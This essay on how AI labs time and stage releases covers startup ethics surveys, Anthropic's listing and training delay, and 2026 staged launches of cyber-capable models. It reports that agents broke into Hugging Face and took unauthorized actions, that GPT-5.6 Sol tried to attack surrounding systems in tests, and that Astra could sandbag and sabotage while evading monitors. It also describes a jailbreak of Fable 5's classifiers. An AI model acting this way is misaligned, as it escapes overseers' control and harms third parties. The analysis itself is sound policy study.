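Researchers have studied AI startups more systematically than the big labs, although most startups never build an advanced model. For *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) contacted 3,790 startups worldwide in early 2021, and 225 (6%) responded. The companies were about four years old on average, and almost half had fewer than 11 employees. The researchers asked whether each company had ethical AI principles, and whether it had ever lost business, staff or data by following them.

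Of the 160 startups in the main analysis, 93 (58%) had principles. Because of them, 37 had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the startups with principles had done at least one of these. Dropping training data is the closest of the three to a release decision, because a startup that has to find replacement data will probably launch later.

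*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports on a larger version of the survey, with 376 responses from 4,593 startups (8%). The share with principles barely changed, at 59%. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary of this version, 40% of the companies with a policy had never applied it at a cost, so roughly a third of all respondents had principles that they had applied at a cost. The true share among all startups may be lower, because founders who care about ethics were probably more willing to answer. The researchers adjusted the first survey for differences in age and location between companies that replied and those that did not, but they could not adjust for attitudes.

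The evidence on investors is contradictory. In the abstract of their 2022 working paper, Bessen and colleagues wrote that startups with institutional investors, meaning professional funds that invest after the earliest stage, were more likely to have principles. But their tables show that these startups were 25 percentage points less likely to have them. In a further analysis, startups with both institutional investors and funding from before 2020 were more likely to have principles than those with only the pre-2020 funding. When the coefficients are added up, startups with both were still about 17 points less likely to have principles than startups with neither.

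The abstract of the published version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), does not include the claim about institutional investors. An earlier summary, *Ethics and AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021), found no link between funding and principles. Fewer than 20 startups are classed in the tables as having institutional investors, so a handful of companies could change the result. The survey is not good evidence that professional investors make startups more principled.

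Links with technology companies made a clearer difference. Startups that worked with another technology company to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. Startups with experience of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, were 24 points more likely to have principles. Established companies may use training programs or contracts to pass on their rules to startups that depend on them, and they may also choose partners that already have principles. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't separate these explanations, and it didn't cover the size of the partner.

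Investors may still reward caution when it is expensive. Impink found that having principles brought no extra funding, but that startups that had dropped data, turned down business or hired minority programmers went on to raise more. Gilbert + Tobin report that taking one such action made little difference and that the relationship became significant at three or more. The researchers think investors value these actions because they are harder to fake than a policy copied from another company's website. But a startup that is doing well hires more people, can afford to refuse a customer and finds it easier to raise money, so success could explain both the actions and the funding.

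For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young US startups, mostly in healthcare, business analytics or fitness. Many wanted to test methodically and make modest claims, but felt pressure from investors and clients, who often lacked the technical knowledge to appreciate this or cared more about the business. The entrepreneurs responded by exaggerating in public while trying to keep their standards inside the company. They were annoyed by competitors who called ordinary software "AI", but admitted to similar marketing themselves.

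If investors can't tell a well-tested product from a badly tested one, careful testing doesn't help a startup raise money from them. Klein and Leffler described a similar problem between sellers and buyers.

These studies mostly concern bias, privacy and exaggerated marketing. None measured how long the startups tested a product or whether a funding round changed a launch date. They show that small companies often have principles and sometimes give something up to follow them, but this is weak evidence about how a lab decides whether to release a model that can hack.

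### Tests squeezed to fit a launch date

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that staff had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI published the model's system card almost three months after the release. The card rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release.

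Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg article, reports that Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

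OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about a week on the disputed tests. OpenAI kept its launch date and fitted the tests in, while Anthropic delayed its launch without knowing whether the tests would take a week or several months. Anthropic's choice is stronger evidence of care, although the delay turned out to be short and did the company little harm. It also shows that a big funding round does not always force a lab to launch on schedule. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition may explain why it kept its date at least as well as pressure from investors does.

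### What two scandals cost xAI

xAI's record shows how investors responded after a release went wrong. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Elon Musk's social network, after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day. Within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

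The second scandal began around the end of 2025, when users used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. On 6 January 2026, while the scandal was in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. The press had reported on the talks in November, so many of the investors had probably agreed to terms before the scandal, but they still went ahead with the deal.

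Governments had more effect on the product. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and in mid-January xAI stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. In February, SpaceX bought xAI at a reported price above its January valuation, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is poor evidence of what outside investors thought. SpaceX then held a record $75 billion stock market listing in June (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*), but its shareholders were buying a rocket and satellite business as well as a chatbot.

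Neither scandal visibly slowed xAI's funding, and the first did not delay its next model. It is unclear from the dates whether later models would have been released sooner without the January scandal. Investors had little reason to react, because the harm fell on the people in the images, most of whom had no business with xAI to withdraw.

### A lab that sells caution

A young company with little to lose may still hold back a model, as Anthropic did with Claude, though Anthropic also had much to gain from a reputation for safety. It finished training the first version in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. According to *Time*'s *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei thought releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he held it back for more safety testing and because he feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and *Time* estimates that the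 decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected he had made the right choice, but that it was not clear-cut.

Amodei has since told *Fortune* that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its safety work, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). He also hopes to get rivals to copy its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few people.

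Market evidence offers some support for this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on business customers. These customers also pay more for its models, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic collected nearly two-thirds of spending on Vercel, a platform for software developers, even though open models processed more than half of the text there. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a higher price gives a seller something to lose by cheating.

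But customers may be paying for better answers. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to model quality, since users disliked several versions of Claude while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He expected Opus 5.5 to restore growth. If he is right, customers reacted to weak models within months, and Anthropic had a strong reason to release the next one quickly.

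Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer who uses Claude daily argues that the company's warnings keep appearing close to launches and fundraising, though he admits he can't prove that anyone planned the timing. In a busy company almost any essay will fall near a launch, so the pattern is weak evidence of insincerity, but it does show that Anthropic could warn about speed without interrupting its sales.

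Amodei acknowledges that leading the industry helps Anthropic spread good practices but also speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's standards are still too low, so the extra speed does more harm than copying those standards does good. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, which fits the record better than either the company's account or that of its harshest critics.

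### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a listing. It published its prospectus on 26 October. The document is unusually useful for judging a lab's incentives because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Anthropic says in the prospectus that it releases models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence". More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak. If it paused releases for six months, all its models would be in the older group that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. Customers would probably keep using many of today's newer models as they aged, so revenue wouldn't fall by 80%, but Anthropic could lose customers to any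 rival with a better model.

Anthropic's spending is also hard to reduce. Since late 2025, it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, or about six at the pace of the third quarter, when it took in $16.8 billion. A venture-funded startup hurries because it may run out of cash, whereas Anthropic has plenty of cash but needs growth to meet commitments several times as large. It has no advertising or cloud business to bring in revenue if Claude stops selling.

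Anthropic also warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained competitors, and that it may not earn a return on its safety spending. But it warns of risks from moving quickly too. Some of a model's abilities may come to light only after release, in which case Anthropic might have to withdraw or retrain it (The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). If AI speeds up the development of new models, there may not be enough time to evaluate and protect them.

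Shareholders have little power to choose between these risks. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Impatient shareholders therefore can't vote the founders out for holding back a model. They can sell their shares, and if that lowers the share price, it would be more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and employees' shares would be worth less.

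Founders with this much control can also release models too soon, so the arrangement protects careful releases only as long as the founders want them. They too profit from growth, since their stake of about 10% would be worth around $130 billion at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The public offering raised $81 billion, according to the Associated Press in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That figure appears to exclude the private sale to investors such as Google and Microsoft. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Amodei published his second essay on slowing AI development eleven days after the listing.

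Amodei's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He says it moves "from November to January". The Associated Press and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also describe a delay to the start of training, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says that Anthropic put off releasing its latest model for six weeks. In a separate passage, which CyberScoop quotes, Amodei says Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect dangerous requests. He gives no end date for that pause.

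| Measure | Length | Likely effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Later start to pretraining the next model | At least six weeks; longer if safety work is unfinished in January | A new model may arrive later in 2027 |
| Pause in general release of some new models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Some models arrive late now |
| Delay to full internal use of one model | Not stated | Little direct effect |
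| Wait before using a new model for research on more capable ones | 14 days after training | Little direct effect |

The release pause affects release decisions most directly, but the training delay got most of the headlines. Starting pretraining later can delay a future release, but it doesn't show that the model will get more testing when it is ready. Anthropic says it is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

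Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company now improves its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, so six weeks could now bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did then.

A company growing 45% a quarter grows about 19% in six weeks. If a delay stopped its growth for six weeks and growth then resumed at the same rate, sales in every later quarter would be roughly 16% lower than without the delay, or $2.6 billion lower on sales of $16.8 billion. The real cost to Anthropic is probably far smaller, because it is still selling models it has already trained and may make up some of the lost time.

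Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. However, it has given outside evaluators from METR and other organizations access similar to that of employees. The evaluators could confirm whether training had started and whether staff had moved, if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

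The share price does not show what investors thought. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. The training delay was also not entirely news. Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", as Tech Trenches notes. An event study would need a record of how the shares normally moved, and they had traded for only six days before 30 November.

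The prospectus also shows that Anthropic decided on the training delay before it listed, so neither stock market pressure nor a wish to impress new shareholders after the listing can explain the original decision. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the company had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks earlier in the year, after its agents took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back.

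Anthropic was already preparing to list when it made these changes. It could have been acting on its stated principles or protecting its valuation, since a serious incident just before the listing would have been very expensive. Either motive would have led to the same pause. Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that, apart from bringing in outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. By the end of November, Anthropic was describing several of its steps as unilateral. It may have changed its mind, or it may have avoided promising investors more caution than it was sure it would deliver.

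### OpenAI before its own listing

OpenAI also became more cautious in public during the autumn, although it had not listed. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

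OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). It also plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although this information is commercially sensitive. These steps are more concrete than a general call for caution, but the statement sets no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body, as Tech Trenches observes, so outsiders can't yet tell when OpenAI would have to stop.

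OpenAI's planned stock market listing could explain why it now sounds more careful, since a company about to sell shares benefits from reassuring investors and officials. Yeni Safak reports that OpenAI is waiting until 2027 to see how the market receives Anthropic. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face and, as Prothom Alo reports, hijacked a German website, and in September the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Under that much scrutiny, it would probably sound more careful even if it had no plans to list.

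Both companies also stand to gain if the law requires caution. Amodei wants a law requiring outside testing and letting regulators halt a model that lacks adequate safeguards. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford this more easily than a lab trying to catch up. That doesn't make the proposals bad, since a common rule would also let a company slow down without falling behind its rivals, but it makes them a poor guide to what either company would do without the rule.

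By 5 December, Anthropic had been listed for sixteen days and OpenAI had not listed. Any difference between them could come from their models, recent incidents or leaders rather than the listing. Anthropic had also made its main decisions about the delay while it was still private. A fair test would compare how long each lab tests its models, and how often it moves a launch date, for at least a year before and after a listing. It would also need to include labs that stayed private throughout that period, because the whole industry was under pressure after the summer's break-ins.

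In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin training or extend the delay. This time it will have public shareholders, so the decision will be early evidence of how a stock market listing affects such choices.

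## How staged release works and who uses it

The pause Amodei announced in November covers only the general release of new models, so Anthropic can still offer them to vetted customers. Labs had already been staging releases this way. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a top model to a small group first, citing the danger of cyberattacks.

### From the first users to wide access

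A lab's own staff use a new model first. Thousands of Google employees were already working with Gemini 4 Argon when the company announced it, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. The lab then gives access to a small outside group. In 2026 that group has mostly been security teams, because a model that finds flaws in software can help repair them as well as exploit them. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing for these teams, OpenAI runs Daybreak Blue, and Google runs the Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as open to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

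These teams need the abilities that the lab wants to keep from everyone else. Google therefore gives trusted defenders Argon without its guardrails against cyberattacks. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to vetted organizations as Mythos 5 and to the public, with much stronger safeguards, as Fable 5.

The lab then monitors how people use the model. Anthropic keeps data from Fable customers for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this rule hurts the company with customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes automated classifiers that check GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and actions, and stop activity that looks unauthorized.

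Before widening access, the lab has to decide that the model is safe enough for the next group. OpenAI ties this decision to its safety framework. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only the goal.

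A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI released Astra after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic based its case for Fable 5 on thousands of hours of attempted attacks by its own teams, private firms and the US and British governments. None of these attempts found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Both companies gave test results but no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what result would have delayed the next step.

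The lab adds safeguards as more people get access. The main safeguards on Fable 5 are misuse classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately sets to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer a safety margin. Suppose customers send 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. A narrow margin might block 90 of the harmful requests and 200 legitimate ones, while a wide margin might block 99 and 1,500. The wide margin would stop nine more harmful requests and block 1,300 more legitimate ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

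Identity checks let the lab relax this margin for people it trusts. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access, each with fewer blocks than ordinary customers face (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

The lab can also narrow access after release. The mildest step is to send a single request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when Fable's classifiers flag it. OpenAI's monitor can pause a task until the user reviews it. If these measures fail, the lab can suspend accounts or withdraw the whole model.

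### GPT-2 and the dispute over holding back

Staged release began in February 2019 at OpenAI, then a small lab with no commercial product. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It published the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but held back the largest, with about 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

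*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral study based partly on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, explains why this caused a dispute. AI researchers were expected to put their software online soon after publishing a paper, so that others could check the results and build on them. Shevlane writes that AI systems left the lab with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treated them as scientific knowledge and not as hazardous machines. When OpenAI broke with this custom, critics replied that nobody could verify claims about a model they couldn't obtain, and some suspected that the warnings were a way to get attention.

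A second dispute was over whether one lab could achieve anything by holding back a model. Shevlane found that staged release depends on coordination, and OpenAI couldn't make others cooperate. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, and argued that such a generator was also the best tool for detecting it. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2 and decided not to publish his copy after talking to OpenAI, but two researchers from Brown University published a copy of the full-size model in August. OpenAI's staged release therefore delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months, rather than the nine months in its own schedule.

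OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Nobody can tell which, because there was no full release in February to compare it with.

In 2020 OpenAI changed its method, keeping the weights of its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and letting outsiders use the model through a programming interface. Shevlane writes that one strength of this form of control is that the developer can make changes over time. The 2026 releases depend on the same ability. Labs that publish weights, as DeepSeek and Mistral have done, can stage a release only until the weights are public.

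OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, three years before Google gave limited access to LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, so the practice did not start with large companies. Staging cost OpenAI little at the time because it had nothing to sell, but by 2026, holding a model back meant giving up sales.

### The 2026 releases

The table covers the four releases in 2026 for which the labs published the most about their reasons and first users.

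| Model and date | Kind of lab | Stated reason for caution | First outside users | Time to general access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Startup-born | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organizations | Anthropic planned none | Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is open only to vetted organizations |
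| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Startup-born | Same abilities, released with safeguards | Ordinary customers | None, but nine weeks after Mythos Preview; suspended from 12 June to 1 July | Its successor, Fable 5.2, is on general sale |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Startup-born | Critical level of cybersecurity ability | Some cybersecurity customers | One day to Business and Pro plans; a few days to Plus | OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |
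| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Established | Misuse by hackers | Vetted security experts in the Fairwind Program | About two weeks to paying users | On sale to paying users since mid-October |

Mythos Preview has been restricted the longest. Anthropic never planned to release it generally, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that Anthropic still gives only vetted security and life-science organizations access to the Mythos models. One expansion added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic built Fable for the public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes it as the company's first generally released model of that power.

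OpenAI's stages were much shorter. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet new security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business and Pro customers began to get it a day later. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available*, it reached the $20 Plus plan a few days after the launch. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back later that month, is a different model.

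Google announced Argon without a date for general access. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that the company opened it to paying customers two weeks later. Google had set the order of access in advance, with paid programming customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan near the front.

That order has little to do with safety. Someone who pays $100 a month is no less likely to be a hacker than someone who pays nothing, although a payment record makes the customer easier to trace. Powerful models are also expensive to run. OpenAI never gave free users its previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and offered them a lighter one instead. A staged release can therefore be both a safety check and a way to ration access, and a company can describe both as caution.

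### How officials came to shape releases

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a specific advanced AI model.

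The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic did not deny the bypass but argued that it was trivial. Weaker models the company tested, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code.

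The dispute therefore turned on how bad a bypass must be before a lab has to withdraw a model. Anthropic said that perfect resistance was probably impossible, so a standard under which one narrow bypass is enough would stop every company from releasing anything. It has since proposed scoring each bypass on four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker could already do with other tools?
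- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

The Amazon bypass would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Officials did not publish their reasoning, so outsiders had very little to check Anthropic's case against.

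The government restored access in stages too. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, while other partners, including foreign ones, had to wait. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. No law required companies to get such approval before selling a model.

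US officials have since influenced releases at both established companies and startups. They asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Washington then set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), and Google gave the government early access to Argon under it. Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to its models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers work beside the government's testers.

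This vetting is less voluntary than its name suggests, because a lab that declines it knows what happened to Fable 5. Outsiders also cannot judge how strict the process is. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted shortly before Astra's release that the government had not published the details.

Secrecy also makes it hard to show that officials treat companies alike. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the government must be able to block a dangerous model in extraordinary cases. But he told reporters that this order did not follow a clear, rules-based process, and warned against "impulse and political favoritism", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration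 Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. There is no public evidence that the dispute led to the order, but published criteria would let officials answer the suspicion that it did.

The government's role also makes the later releases weaker evidence of a lab's own caution. By September, OpenAI and Google had good reason to expect trouble if they released a model with dangerous hacking skills to everyone at once. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, before any such order, so its decision is the best evidence of caution among the three. Even that decision may not have been entirely independent, because Anthropic was already discussing the model with officials.

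### What the stages caught

Staging can make a release safer by revealing faults in the model while few people use it. It can also give other people time to prepare for what the model can do.

The evidence for the second benefit is better. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers fixed both before Anthropic described them. An immediate public release would have given attackers the model on the same day as developers. But the benefit depends on how fast developers can fix flaws, and in April Anthropic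 was still withholding details of many that nobody had fixed.

A longer stage is more likely to reveal faults in the model itself. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 tasks, and the first users run 10,000 tasks a day. The chance that the fault has appeared is about 10% after one day, the gap between Astra's first customers and its Business and Pro customers. It rises to about 75% after two weeks, the time Google took with Argon, and almost 100% after nine weeks, the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The fault rate and task volume are invented, and someone still has to notice the fault, but the example shows why a one-day stage can catch only common problems.

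The choice of first users matters as much. Vetted security teams have no reason to attack the safeguards as a criminal would, and some of them use a version without those safeguards. Anthropic learned a lot about the model's abilities during the nine weeks with Mythos Preview but could learn less about Fable's classifiers. It had planned for this, saying it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. Even so, the government learned of the Amazon bypass only after Fable was on sale.

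Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company has separately adjusted Fable's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. These corrections show that a hosted model can improve after release, but Anthropic was using the public as testers when it made them.

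OpenAI made most of its reported improvements to Astra before any customer had it. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also tested the models with a scenario based on the Hugging Face break-in, giving them very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The weeks of delay in August contributed more to these improvements than the one-day stage in September. Some of the improvement also came from Astra's training, which began before the delay.

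OpenAI released Astra with a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that it saw this mainly when it instructed the model to misbehave. But OpenAI's plan for catching misbehavior after release relies partly on reading that reasoning, so one safeguard became less reliable as the model became more capable.

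Google said it would use feedback from Argon's first users to refine its safeguards before the wider launch. Coverage of that launch in Digital Trends and in Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* discusses prices, speed and performance but mentions no faults found by early users, though they may have found several. Without a list of what changed in those two weeks, there is no way to tell whether the early stage was useful or only delayed the wider launch.

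Few labs publish enough to settle how staged release works and who uses it. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, seven disclosed their release stages. Naming the stages is also easier than stating what a model must do to move from one to the next. A lab could make its stages checkable by publishing, after each one, how many people used the model, what faults they found, and which faults it fixed before continuing.

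### Publicity, favored partners and internal use

Critics of GPT-2 suspected that OpenAI called the model dangerous to advertise it, and people suspect the same about Mythos. A warning attracts attention and can make customers want a product they can't have. Anthropic also planned to charge partners for Mythos Preview once $100 million in free credits ran out. The price was $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and $125 per million output tokens, about three times what Mythos 5.2 costs now.

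But publicity alone would not explain why the UK AI Security Institute's tests confirmed Claude Mythos's hacking ability. The software developer Simon Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, thought the restriction reasonable in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the program. It could have been both sincere and pleased with the attention. OpenAI gave a better reason to doubt the restriction two weeks later, when it began selling GPT-5.5, which has a similar hacking ability.

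Early access also gives the chosen users an advantage. Anthropic's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that outperformed its rivals on ordinary programming as well as security. A small software company competing with one of these partners had to wait for access. The choice also favors companies Anthropic already knows, such as Amazon, whose cloud business is a launch partner, and Google and Microsoft, which both own Anthropic shares.

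The defense of giving these companies early access is that they maintain software billions of people use, so the flaws they repair no longer threaten their competitors' customers either. Anthropic also admitted the Linux Foundation, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and let maintainers of open-source software apply. This is a good argument for giving the partners a security tool, but a weaker one for giving them a general-purpose assistant. Labs could reduce the unfairness by restricting early access to defensive work and by publishing admission criteria that a small company could meet. Google restricted access in this way in July, when it piloted a specialized security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, with governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026).

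The most serious objection to staged release is that it starts too late. A model can do harm while only the lab's staff have access, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Vetting outside customers would not have prevented this. By the time a lab gives its first partner access, employees may have used the model for weeks, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

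OpenAI has responded by treating internal use as a stage with its own entry test. Astra had to pass an evaluation of its behavior before staff could use it, and the company monitors its actions during training and internal use. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks after the break-in and restarted one large training run only on 28 August, under stricter security rules. These steps answer the objection better than any change to the customer list could. But OpenAI still grades the test itself, and government vetting before release comes too late to check it.

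### The cost of taking a model back

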